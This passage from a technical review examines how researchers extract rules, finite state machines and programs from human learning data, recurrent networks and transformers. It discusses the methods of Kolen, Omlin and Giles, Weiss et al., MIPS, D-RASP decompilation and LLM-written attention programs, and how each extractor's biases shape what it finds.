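Different primitives therefore predict different learning curves. With only "and", "or" and "not", the model needs more examples to reach "circle or blue, but not both" than to reach "circle or blue". If the language also has "if and only if", the first rule shortens to "not (circle if and only if blue)", and the model should reach it sooner. The errors along the way are also informative, because each interim rule predicts mistakes on particular objects. When the right rule is "there is a smaller blue object", one model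 first selects the largest objects, then selects objects that have anything smaller in their set, and only then reaches the rule.

Each concept had two sequences of objects, and different people saw each one. Piantadosi and colleagues fitted each model, including the probability of each primitive, to the answers on one sequence and tested it on the other. The table gives the results for concepts that need only Boolean logic. A model's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability it gave to people's answers on the second sequence, and the middle column shows how far each model's log-likelihood fell below the best model's.

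| Language | Shortfall from the best | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| and, or, not, implies, if and only if | 0 | 88% |
| and, or, not, if and only if | 8 | 88% |
| "Or" groups joined by "and" | 36 | 89% |
| "And" groups joined by "or" | 47 | 89% |
| and, or, not | 130 | 87% |
| and, or, not, implies | 144 | 87% |
| If-then rules with one conclusion (Horn clauses) | 185 | 87% |
| not-and only | 519 | 84% |
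| not-or only | 563 | 85% |
| Best language, no preference for simple rules | 2,825 | 77% |
| No rules, only similarity to earlier examples | 7,338 | 55% |

"Not-and" and "not-or" can each express every Boolean concept on its own, but the data are strong evidence against both as descriptions of how people learn. The data do not single out one language. The order of the top four changed when Piantadosi and colleagues repeated the fitting. The top language also did not differ significantly from plain "and, or, not" in a statistical test, although the test did reject the four languages below "and, or, not" in the table.

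A good fit to behaviour is poor evidence for a set of primitives unless researchers have also tested alternatives. The not-and language explains 84 per cent of the variation in people's answers, which would look impressive if it were the only language tested, but other languages predict the same answers better.

The researchers also compared 16 languages on all 108 concepts, including those that need quantifiers such as "there exists" and "for all". The best language had those two quantifiers and "at most one", and it was significantly better than every other. Adding quantifiers over properties, as in "there is a colour that all the objects share", made the predictions worse in every combination. The best language explained only 66 per cent of the variation. Many people never learned the harder concepts and seem to have settled on simpler rules that most of the languages could express, so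 their answers did little to distinguish between the languages.

### How far learning data can identify a language

These estimates depend on the assumed learning rule. If people forget examples differently from the model, or favour short rules more or less strongly than it does, the fit may compensate by favouring the wrong primitives. Testing on new sequences penalises a model for fitting noise, but it cannot expose a mistake that all the candidates share. Individual participants also often seemed to grasp a rule suddenly and then answer almost perfectly, while the model describes a group average that improves gradually. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the model's probabilities and people's answers is an assumption. They add that an adult's primitives may be shortcuts learned in childhood, and that the experiment measures what people learn easily, which is narrower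 than what they can think.

Carcassi and Szymanik (2023), in *The Boolean Language of Thought is recoverable from learning data*, tested the method on simulated people whose primitives were known. They found that it could in principle recover the vast majority of Boolean languages, but that success depended crucially on the experiment's design. According to Szymanik's *Abstracting (in) the Language of Thought*, four yes-or-no properties defined 16 objects and therefore 65,536 possible categories, and each of the 358 candidate languages could express every category.

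In one design, simulated participants saw 1, 5, 10 or 15 examples from a category and judged the remaining objects. The analysis recovered their language better when there were more participants (from one to 250), when they preferred short formulas more strongly, and when the language had fewer operations. In the other design, participants judged all 16 objects one at a time and learned the right answer after each. The simulation stopped after 250 participants, or earlier if one language passed 95 per cent probability. When participants strongly preferred short formulas, this design recovered most of the languages and rarely identified a wrong one. Choosing each object to be as informative as possible did not help.

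The preference for short formulas matters so much because it is the only way a language affects behaviour in these simulations. If participants barely favour short formulas, all 358 languages predict nearly the same answers, and adding more objects will not help much to tell the languages apart.

These conditions are also easier than those of any real experiment, because the simulated participants learned by exactly the rule that the simulated experimenter assumed. Szymanik expects recovery from real people to be much harder. Languages with more operations are harder to recover, and the best-scoring language in the study by Piantadosi and colleagues had five logical operations.

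Learning curves can also follow formula length in systems not built from logical operations. Carcassi and Szymanik found in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* that neural networks generally needed more effort to learn categories with longer formulas. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld found a similar pattern in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, where language models learned concepts from examples in a prompt. Researchers could therefore apply the method to a language model by comparing how well rival sets of primitives predict its answers to new examples. The best-fitting set would describe which concepts the model learns easily, but not how the network computes them.

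## State machines and code extracted from recurrent networks

To find out how a network computes, a researcher needs its internal states as well as its answers. Recurrent networks are convenient to study because one list of numbers, the hidden state, holds everything they retain from the symbols read so far. Many researchers have tried to extract finite state machines from these hidden states.

A finite state machine has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. For example, four states are enough to recognise the strings of 0s and 1s that never contain three 0s in a row. Three states record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth records that three 0s in a row have already appeared.

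### Reading a machine off the hidden states

Frank and Jacobsson (2010), in *Sentence-processing in echo state networks*, list four steps that the usual extraction methods share:

- Run the network on many strings and record its hidden states.
- Divide the hidden states into clusters, each of which is a candidate state.
- For each cluster and input symbol, tabulate which cluster comes next.
- Merge clusters that give the same outputs whatever symbols follow.

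In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) form the clusters with a grid. They cut the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, so a network with N units has q^N cells. Their worked example uses two units and q = 3, which gives nine cells. Starting from the initial hidden state, they try each symbol, number each new cell the network reaches, and continue from there. The network reaches six cells, and merging the equivalent ones gives the smallest machine for strings without three 0s in a row.

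The extracted machine depends on the grid. From one network, Omlin and Giles extracted three different machines by setting q to 3, 6 and 8, and all three classified every training string correctly. They recommend choosing the machine with the fewest states, by Occam's razor. To test this rule, they trained 25 networks for each training set size on strings from a random ten-state machine. The table shows the average error rate, in percent, on random strings of length 100.

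| Training strings | Network | Smallest consistent machine | Other consistent machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| 700 | 7.07 | 1.35 | 3.24 |
| 300 | 26.23 | 12.00 | 19.84 |
| 100 | 48.50 | 38.52 | 38.63 |
| 50 | 61.17 | 42.91 | 42.23 |

With enough training strings, the smallest machine matched the original language better than the network did, which also made it a worse description of the network. With 1,000 training strings, the machine and the network must have disagreed on at least 4.6 per cent of the test strings on average. This was a success for Omlin and Giles, who wanted the grammar behind the data. But a researcher who wanted the network's ontology would attribute to the network a simplicity that came from the rule for selecting the machine.

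Merging has a similar effect. Every machine for a given language reduces to the same smallest machine, so merging removes any distinction between hidden states that doesn't affect later outputs. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to build a network by hand from a machine, with one cluster for each combination of state and symbol. For a machine with four states and two symbols, that could mean eight clusters. Merging would return only the four states, omitting that the network also tracks the last symbol.

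### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that extracted state machines can be illusions. One reason is that clustering groups hidden states by how close they are, but two hidden states count as the same machine state only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input. Nearby hidden states may not meet this condition, because in some networks they move apart exponentially.

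Kolen's example network has three units and no input. It outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen started it from a thousand hidden states inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the states lay on both sides of the output boundary, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region that the network visits.

Smaller clusters do not solve this problem. Another of Kolen's systems takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole part, so 0.4 becomes 0.8 and 0.8 becomes 0.6. Suppose an extractor divides the range into thirds called A, B and C. Both 0.1 and 0.2 are in A, but doubling takes 0.1 to 0.2, still in A, and 0.2 to 0.4, in B. The extracted machine's next state therefore seems random, although the system is deterministic. Dividing the range into a larger number of equal parts gives the same result, because doubling stretches each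 part over two parts. Without input, a deterministic machine with finitely many states must eventually repeat a cycle, but from most starting numbers this system never does.

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that such conflicts usually occur when a clustering method fills in its table. Omlin and Giles's method doesn't reveal them, because it continues only from the first hidden state to reach each cell.

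Kolen's other argument is about the kind of machine an extractor finds. Computer scientists rank languages by the memory needed to recognise them. A finite state machine can recognise a regular language. A context-free language may also need a stack, an unlimited pile of symbols from which only the top one can be read or removed. A context-sensitive language may need more flexible memory than a stack.

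Suppose a point moves round a circle by 50 degrees between observations, starting at 5 degrees. An observer writes r when the point is in the first half of the circle and l when it is in the second. The first four observations, at 5, 55, 105 and 155 degrees, give r, and the next four give l. The following rotation has observations at 45, 95 and 145 degrees in the first half, then four in the second, so the record begins

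rrrrllll rrrllll.

Half a circle takes 3.6 steps, so every run has three or four symbols. A slower point gives longer runs, but the two runs in a rotation still differ in length by at most one. The rotations of points moving at many speeds together form a language that contains rⁿlⁿ, rⁿlⁿ⁺¹ and rⁿ⁺¹lⁿ for every n. No finite state machine can recognise it, because the number of r's to remember has no upper limit. The language is context-free, since a recogniser with a stack can add an item for each r and remove one for each l.

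Now suppose the observer divides the circle into thirds and writes r, c and l. The same moving point gives

rrrcclll rrcclll.

Over many speeds, the language consists of strings with a run of r's, then c's, then l's. The runs can be any length, as long as no two differ in length by more than one. A stack can compare the c's with the r's, but this uses up the record of the r's before the l's arrive. So the language is now context-sensitive and not context-free, although the motion hasn't changed. Kolen concludes that "the researcher's bias" determines whether a system counts as a finite state machine.

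The unlimited counting in this example appears only when the observer combines many points moving at different speeds. With two regions, a single point at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of rotation. Also, when a network accepts or rejects strings, its inputs and outputs are fixed before anyone extracts a machine, so the observer can't change the class of language it accepts. Kolen's argument is stronger when the researcher has to decide how to label the outputs or describes the hidden states themselves.

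### Networks that implement a finite state machine

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mimic the states of the smallest machine for that computation. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* states the result for networks that perform the computation robustly. Each state of the machine then has its own region of hidden states with some volume, and the regions don't overlap. From any point in a region, the network gives the same outputs as the machine from the corresponding state. Nearby hidden states may still move apart, but this doesn't affect the outputs.

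*Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995) explains that the grid method recovers the machine from such a network if the grid is fine enough. This answers Kolen's first argument for networks that meet the condition, but leaves open which networks do and how fine the grid must be.

*Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) proved that networks with noise in their hidden states can perform only finite-state computations. *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* (Maass and Orponen) showed that even arbitrarily small amounts of noise have this effect. But neither result guarantees that the equivalent finite-state machine will be small enough to read, and software networks usually run without added noise.

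Blair and Pollack tested individual networks. Their method first divides the hidden states into those the network accepts and those it rejects. It then splits each region according to where the next symbol leads, and repeats this until each symbol leads from any given region into only one region. The regions depend on the network's own behaviour rather than on how close hidden states are to each other. As the grid laid over the hidden states gets finer, the number of regions should level off if the network implements a finite state machine, and keep growing if it doesn't.

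They trained two-unit networks on seven small sets of strings that Masaru Tomita introduced in 1982. The table gives the size of the largest machine they extracted once each network had learned its training set.

| Tomita set | 200 × 200 grid | 500 × 500 grid | Tomita's smallest machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
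| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

The fifth network had no visible clusters, yet the method found a seven-state machine on the finer grid. With further training, the fourth and sixth networks settled into machines of four and three states. The second, third and seventh showed no sign of doing so even after 10,000 passes through the data.

After 371 training passes, the method extracted machines with up to 2,564 states from the fourth network. One more pass changed the weights by only about 0.004, but the method then extracted Tomita's four-state machine. The network fitted the training strings before and after that pass, so an extractor that searched for the smallest machine consistent with those strings could have returned the same four-state machine both times.

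Blair and Pollack conclude that the languages simple for these networks may differ from those simple in automata theory. Their training sets were very small, and they suggest that fuller ones might have led to finite-state behaviour more often. In Muškardin and colleagues' study of 1,350 networks trained on regular languages, clusters of hidden states did match the states of the known machines in most cases.

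### Searching for counterexamples

A fixed set of clusters can be too coarse or too fine. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav avoid fixing the clusters in advance by using L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* builds a finite state machine from answers about whether particular strings belong to the language and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the proposed machine is wrong, the answer must include a string that the machine misclassifies.

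A network can classify a string directly, but checking whether a whole machine matches the network is much harder. Weiss and colleagues start by treating all hidden states as one region. When L* proposes a machine, they compare it with a second machine built from the current regions. If the two machines disagree about a string, the network's classification shows which one is wrong. If it is L*'s machine, L* receives the string as a counterexample, and if it is the machine built from the regions, the method splits a region and continues. Each state in the final machine therefore corresponds to a difference that some actual string revealed.

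Weiss and colleagues' method recovered all seven Tomita languages from larger networks in under two seconds each. They also tried it on 54 networks trained on random regular languages, and in 36 cases it extracted exactly the training language. On networks like these, an Omlin and Giles grid that divided each unit's range into only two intervals often produced over 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

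The search can also expose errors that ordinary tests miss. One network learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100 per cent accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search soon found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". After 178 seconds L* proposed a 134-state machine whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the search then ran out of time.

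L* can produce only finite state machines, which affects what it extracts from a network trained on balanced brackets. Each machine it produced could handle brackets up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. A program with a counter could express the general rule in a few symbols, but a finite state machine needs more states for every level. L* would therefore list "inside three brackets" and "inside four brackets" as separate states even if the network used a single count. L* also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, so the network had not learned the rule exactly.

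Weiss and colleagues point out that agreement between the two machines doesn't guarantee that either matches the network. In one of the 54 experiments, the search stopped at a two-state machine that matched the network poorly. Even a perfect match would show only how the network behaves, because L* produces the smallest machine that fits, and the hidden states only help find counterexamples.

### Machines from random recurrent weights

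Researchers have often taken clusters of hidden states as a sign of what a network has learned. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, tested this with a small, untrained network with random weights. Its input strings came from the Reber grammar, an artificial language that psychologists use to study learning. The hidden states clustered by the last few symbols. In this grammar, the last two symbols determine the current state, so the untrained network's clusters matched the grammar's states.

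Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain why. With small initial weights, reading a symbol shrinks the distance between any two hidden states by at least some factor C below 1. If two strings end in the same k symbols, their hidden states differ by at most

Cᵏ × √N,

where N is the number of units and each unit ranges from 0 to 1. With 16 units and C equal to one half, ten shared symbols bring the hidden states within 0.004 of each other. Clustering them therefore produces a model that predicts from recent symbols, even though the network has learned nothing. Tiňo and colleagues recommend extracting such a model before training and using it as the null test for what training adds.

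Echo state networks provide a related test because training changes only their output weights and leaves their recurrent weights random. Frank and Jacobsson compared two of them, each with 100 recurrent units and identical recurrent weights. In one, the input weights reflected how often words occurred next to each other in the training sentences, which gave words of the same grammatical category similar weights. The other had the same input weights, shuffled.

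Both networks predicted the next word of sentences such as "boys like girls that men see". The extractor began with a single state, split states whose next step was ambiguous, and merged equivalent ones. It finished after three rounds with six states for the first network, and after 12 rounds with 190 states for the shuffled one. Since the extractor and the sentences were the same, the difference must have come from the networks. But the six-state machine was not evidence of learned recurrent processing, because both networks had random recurrent weights.

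The researchers' choices also shaped the six states. Frank and Jacobsson converted each output into one of five categories (noun, verb, preposition, "that" or end of sentence) by adding up the probabilities of the words in each category. They note that using a single label for all outputs would have produced a machine with one state, while labels that were too fine would have made the machine needlessly large. All 5,400 sentences had the same grammatical pattern, so the six states mostly follow positions in that pattern. The machine treats male and female nouns alike, which is informative because the training sentences used them in different positions. But the researchers had already supplied the category "noun" in the output labels, so the extractor didn't discover it.

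### From hidden states to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, turned recurrent networks into short Python programs. Their method, MIPS, first chooses a network by searching for the simplest design that can get every test example right. The search varies the size of the hidden state and the width and depth of the parts that update it and produce the output, giving priority to shallow networks. MIPS trains five networks from different random seeds for each design, and a design qualifies if at least one of them gets every test example right.

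MIPS next rewrites the network in a simpler form. If the update is linear, the hidden numbers can be mixed without changing the outputs, as long as the weights change to compensate. MIPS chooses a mixture that reduces the interaction between hidden numbers, then rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number. For a network that adds the last five inputs, this step replaced a program containing constants such as 198 and 483 with one that had five variables, one for each input. These are natural variables for the task, but mixtures of them could have produced the same outputs.

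MIPS then looks for a discrete code in the hidden states. If the states lie on a regular lattice, it assigns whole numbers to the points. If they form 2^b clusters, it labels each cluster with b bits. It tries all (2^b)! ways to assign the labels (24 for two bits, 40,320 for three) and keeps the assignment that gives the shortest Python program.

The last step is symbolic regression, a search for formulas that reproduce the table of hidden states, inputs and outputs. For Boolean functions, MIPS can always list the combinations of inputs that give 1. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also tries a formula based on how many inputs are 1. For whole numbers, it tries a linear formula and then searches expressions of up to six symbols, using operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value.

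MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not solve from examples. The benchmark included only tasks that the recurrent networks had learned perfectly, so the 30 failures came from the extraction. Some networks were too noisy for MIPS to recover an exact table. Others, such as those that found the most common number in a list, used continuous quantities that MIPS could not represent.

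### Binary addition

One of the 32 programs adds two binary numbers, starting with the lowest digits. At each step it reads a digit from each number, c and d, and updates two variables, a and b:

- new a = b xor c xor d
- new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, and 0 otherwise
- output = new a

Here b is the carry, so this is the method children learn at school, in binary. Michaud and colleagues used a proof checker to show that the program works for numbers of any length, but the proof does not cover the network.

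The network's hidden states formed four clusters. If we call them P, Q, R and S, the program implies the following table.

| Cluster | Output | Next if c + d = 0 | Next if c + d = 1 | Next if c + d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | P | Q | R |
| Q | 1 | P | Q | R |
| R | 0 | Q | R | S |
| S | 1 | Q | R | S |

The clusters determine this table, which is the same under all 24 labellings. The table also shows that the carry is more than a convenient name. P and Q always lead to the same next cluster, as do R and S, so all that matters for later steps is which pair the network is in. Grouping the clusters by output instead pairs P with R and Q with S.

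Code length determines how the program expresses these facts. The four clusters can be divided into pairs in three ways, and a two-bit label uses two of them. The remaining division puts P with S and Q with R. A program could use it by storing the carry b and a bit e that is 1 for Q and R. The output would then be b xor e, and the new e would be 1 unless b, c and d were all equal. This program gives the same answers, but MIPS rejects it because it is longer.

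The available formulas matter too. Let n be 1 when there is no carry. If the language allowed comparisons between variables, the updates could be:

- new a = 1 if n = c xor d
- new n = 1 if c + d ≤ n

The conditions take ten symbols and the two formulas MIPS found take twelve, so a small change in the primitives could replace "carry" with "no carry" in the shortest program. This particular change only renames the same distinction. Neither version shows whether the network adds three bits and compares the total with 1, because the table gives only the result of each update.

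The positions of the clusters provide some evidence that doesn't depend on code length. Michaud and colleagues found that the four clusters formed a parallelogram. Two of the three pairings match its sides, and the third matches its diagonals. If the carry and the output matched the sides, that would support using them as the two variables, but MIPS chooses the labels by program length alone. For some other tasks, the clusters had no regular shape.

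The search for the smallest network also affects what can be extracted. For tasks that return the number from k steps earlier, MIPS found networks with k + 1 hidden numbers, just enough to store the current number and the k before it. A larger network could solve the same task while also storing duplicate or unused information. The clean variables in a MIPS program may therefore partly reflect the choice of a small network, even when the program describes that network correctly.

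## Programs extracted from transformers

MIPS could work from a recurrent network's single hidden state, but a transformer keeps a separate vector for every input position, and many of its components write to the same vectors. Three methods from 2026 still extract programs from transformers, and the extractor's biases enter each method at a different stage.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) rewrites a trained network as a very large program and then cuts it down, so the researchers' preferences affect what is removed and what replaces it. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to write the programs, so the result depends on which programs that model tends to write. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi et al., 2026) trains a transformer that can compute only in ways the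 extractor can read, so the researchers' preferences shape the network itself.

### Translating a transformer exactly

A transformer's attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head weights that position and every earlier one, then takes a weighted average of the numbers stored at those positions. Small networks called MLPs then transform the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer converts the result into a score for every possible next token.

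RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, has operations that imitate these steps. Huang and colleagues use their own dialect, D-RASP, which has four main operations:

- Select gives a score to each pair of positions.
- Aggregate turns the scores into weights and averages a variable with them.
- An element-wise operation applies a function at each position.
- Project converts a variable into scores for the next token.

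The translation is easiest to follow for a transformer with one layer and one head. Each position starts with the sum of two vectors, one for the token and one for the position number. The head scores a pair of positions by multiplying their vectors, so the score is the sum of a token-token, a token-position, a position-token and a position-position term. D-RASP gives each term its own select line, with a table whose rows and columns are tokens or positions. A person can read such a table, unlike the network's internal coordinates. The 13-line program also has two aggregate lines that average the tokens and the positions, one line that represents the MLP, five project lines that compute scores, and a final line that adds the scores up.

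Layer normalisation rescales each vector by the spread of its own entries, which prevents the network's computation from splitting into separate terms. Huang and colleagues therefore train a fixed scaling to replace it. If this replacement leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, the translation is exact. No step up to this point favours short programs.

The translation grows quickly with depth. In a network with four heads per layer, each head produces a new version of every existing variable, and splitting the MLP by input doubles the total. The number of variables therefore rises tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a select line for every pair of variables, so the fourth layer alone takes about 16 million lines.

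### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by attaching an adjustable gate to each connection. A closed gate replaces the connection's signal with a constant. They train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs similar to the original network's. They begin with connections between whole components, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines.

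A program passes if every token of its prediction matches the network's on at least 90 per cent of test inputs. Huang and colleagues repeat the pruning with different penalties on size and keep the shortest program that passes. The test is much easier for some tasks than for others. When the task is to find the more common of two bits, a program that always answers 1 would agree with the network about half the time, but no constant answer would work for copying 100 tokens.

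The extracted programs can be very short. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer network and a four-layer network to find the most frequent letter in a string. The programs translated from these networks had 56 and 16,201,616 lines, respectively, and pruning reduced both to the same three-line program. It computes each letter's share of the string, uses the shares as scores, and predicts the letter with the highest score.

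The method then tries to replace learned tables and functions with primitives from a library. For tables, it tries the primitives in a fixed order, starting with one that is all zeros, and accepts the first that keeps at least 95 per cent of the pruned program's agreement with the network. For MLPs, it first tries passing the input through unchanged and skips the other options if agreement stays above 92 per cent. When several primitives meet the threshold, the one that appears in the program can therefore depend on the order in which they are tried.

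Most operations keep their learned form. Primitives replace 34 per cent of select operations, 30 per cent of project operations and 19 per cent of MLP operations. A person has to interpret the rest from heat maps and sample inputs.

### A program for copying

One network learned to copy a list with no repeated tokens, such as 14 23 6 9. The extracted program works as follows:

- For each position, store the token just before it.
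- Find the position whose stored token equals the current token.
- Predict the token at that position.
- If no token gets a high score, predict the end marker.

Suppose the network has already written 14 and 23. The current token is 23, and in the original list 6 comes right after 23, so the program predicts 6. A special rule for the separator between the list and its copy makes the program start the copy with the list's first token.

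Researchers already knew this mechanism from language models, where they call it an induction head, and had proposed it as the RASP solution for copying. For this network, the library made an existing pattern clearer rather than creating it. The library does contain both of the tables the mechanism needs, one for "the previous position" and one for "the same token", but the same diagonal patterns were visible, in a less tidy form, when Huang and colleagues only rounded the learned tables without using any primitives.

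### Which networks the method could decompile

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Earlier researchers had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP programs, so Huang and colleagues expected to decompile only the networks that generalised.

At least one network generalised on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method decompiled a network for each of those eight. It failed on the other three (parity, addition and copying strings with repeated tokens), where no network generalised. Networks generalised on 14 of the 17 formal languages, and the method succeeded on nine of those 14 and on none of the other three.

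The method often fails to produce a short program, so its success can be evidence that a network runs one, as long as success is more likely for such networks than for others. If the method produced a short program for every network, success would not be evidence about any of them. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the failures as a finding about the networks.

However, the method may fail even when there is a short program to find. All five failures on languages where the network generalised came from replacing layer normalisation. One was on the four-state language of strings without three 0s in a row. Another was on balanced brackets nested at most three deep, although the method succeeded for maximum depths of two, four and 12. It seems unlikely that only the depth-three network lacked a short program.

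Testing on long inputs can also make networks that don't generalise harder to decompile, since a short program may be unable to reproduce their erratic answers. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but poor on the longest inputs. When they compared outputs only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, three of the six became decompilable. The other three still almost never matched their extracted programs, so erratic answers on long inputs can't explain those failures.

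The researchers also trained ten networks per task from different random seeds. In the table, a graph shows which parts of the network remain connected after pruning.

| Task | Decompiled | Generalised | Different graphs | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| More common bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| More common bit in three interleaved strings | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
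| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 7 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying backwards | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The method was much more likely to decompile networks that generalised, but there were exceptions. It decompiled two of the ten networks for the interleaved strings, although none of the ten generalised, and it failed on three networks that had learned to copy strings without repeated pairs. The programs are more alike than the graphs, partly because a program doesn't record which layer or head carries out each step.

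### Evidence that the programs depend on the network

The bracket languages show that the method does more than find the shortest program for a task. For depth four, it returned a four-line program that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The program allows another opening bracket while the difference is below four, and it allows the string to end when the numbers are equal. The same approach would work for depth two, but the depth-two program has nine lines because its network weighted opening and closing brackets unequally. The depth-12 program has 14 lines for a similar reason.

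An even better comparison uses one network at two points in its training. The task was to copy strings in which tokens could repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens could not. At step 3,300, the network was at least 99.8 per cent accurate at every length, and its program compared each token of a pair separately and added the scores. By the end of training, the network was about as accurate, but its program first combined three neighbouring tokens into a single variable and then compared those combinations.

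The extractor therefore returned different procedures for two networks with nearly the same behaviour. But the method may have exaggerated the difference, because it looks for combined variables only if splitting the MLP into single-input parts lowers agreement past a threshold. A small change in the network could then lead to a very different program. It would help to know how well each program's structure fits the other network.

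Transformers that run different programs can also produce the same outputs. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two transformers built to detect the pair "ab" that gave matching outputs at all 98 positions tested.

### Evidence that the programs depend on the method

Changing the penalty on size often changes the program. For each of 21 networks, Huang and colleagues compared all the pruning runs that passed the 90 per cent test. Every run gave the same program for ten networks, and for 17, every run's graph either contained the reported graph or was contained in it. The penalty therefore usually affects how much detail the program includes, though for four networks some runs kept different connections.

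Simplifying a program after pruning can make it match the network less closely. For one network trained on the interleaved strings, simplification lowered agreement from 92 to 80 per cent, so the final program would fail the test that the pruned one had passed. Average agreement across all the programs stayed at 95 per cent. The last step also pushes the remaining tables towards zeros and whole numbers while training them on the original task, so both the correct answers and the network's outputs can influence the program. This step stops if agreement with the network falls too far.

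Every extracted program consists of selecting, averaging and transforming because the researchers designed D-RASP, the language the programs are written in, to mirror a transformer. This makes D-RASP good for describing a transformer's steps, but it also means that finding a select operation in a program is not a discovery. Researchers learn from the extraction which connections survive and what their tables contain. For example, the sorting program repeatedly finds the smallest number larger than the one just written, which fits easily into one round of attention per output token. The network sorts almost perfectly, but the program agrees with it on only 90 per cent of lists, so the program leaves out something that the network uses.

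### Programs written by a language model

Hayes and colleagues applied program synthesis to larger models trained on ordinary text, but they tried to explain only each head's attention pattern. For a given sentence, this pattern is a table of the attention weights from each token to the others. The researchers recorded these tables on simple children's stories and gave a summary of the strongest weights to a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. They asked it for a Python function that predicts the table from the sentence alone. The language model then revised its best function once, after seeing examples where the function did well and badly.

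Each program's score is its overlap with the transformer's weights, which is the sum of the smaller of the two weights in each cell divided by the sum of the larger. If a token's weights on two earlier tokens are 0.8 and 0.2, and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67 per cent. An overlap of 69 per cent means the program puts roughly 82 per cent of the weight in the right place.

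The final library had one program for each of 1,664 heads in four models. Hayes and colleagues searched the whole library for the best program for each head, even if it had been written for a different one. The mean overlap between a head and its best program was 69 per cent for GPT-2 small, 74 per cent for TinyLlama and 79 per cent for Llama-3B. An appendix gives lower means for the first two, 61 and 67 per cent. The programs fitted the fourth model, BERT, less well, perhaps because its heads can also attend to later tokens.

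The best program for a head was one written for a different head in 95.8 per cent of cases for GPT-2 (all but six of 144 heads) and 99.9 per cent for TinyLlama (all but one of 704). If each head's best program had been picked at random from those written for its model, about one head in each model would have got its own.

Near-duplicates in the library could explain part of this, since a head's own program might score slightly lower than a near-copy. But according to the appendix, programs written for the head in question had a mean overlap of 46 per cent in GPT-2 and 28 per cent in TinyLlama, far below the best programs. The language model was evidently poor at working out a particular head's pattern from the summary it received, but better at producing a variety of plausible patterns, some of which fitted other heads.

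The collection therefore largely reflects the language model's prior. The prompt adds to this by suggesting positional patterns, such as attention to the first or previous token, syntactic patterns, and mixtures of the two, and by providing tools for grammatical analysis. The researchers use the head's data to choose a program from the collection, but they can choose only among the concepts the collection contains. A null test could directly measure how much the prior and the prompt contribute by giving the language model summaries of shuffled tables and checking whether the resulting collection fits the real heads as well as the original does.

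High overlap can also come from a very simple pattern, because many heads give most of their weight to the first token. Programs that capture this pattern are the best fit for much of GPT-2's early layers. Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with random and uniform attention, but not with a single program that always chooses the first token. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the overlap depends on the more interesting programs.

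### Replacing heads with programs

Hayes and colleagues also tested the programs by causal replacement. Starting with the heads that had the highest overlap, they replaced each head's weights with a program's and ran the rest of the model as usual. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent.

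In one control, each head received a random program from a different category, such as a syntactic program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. The choice of program therefore matters a great deal, even among programs the language model wrote. The categories overlapped more than intended, so some of the "wrong" programs would have resembled the right ones, which probably made the increase in perplexity smaller.

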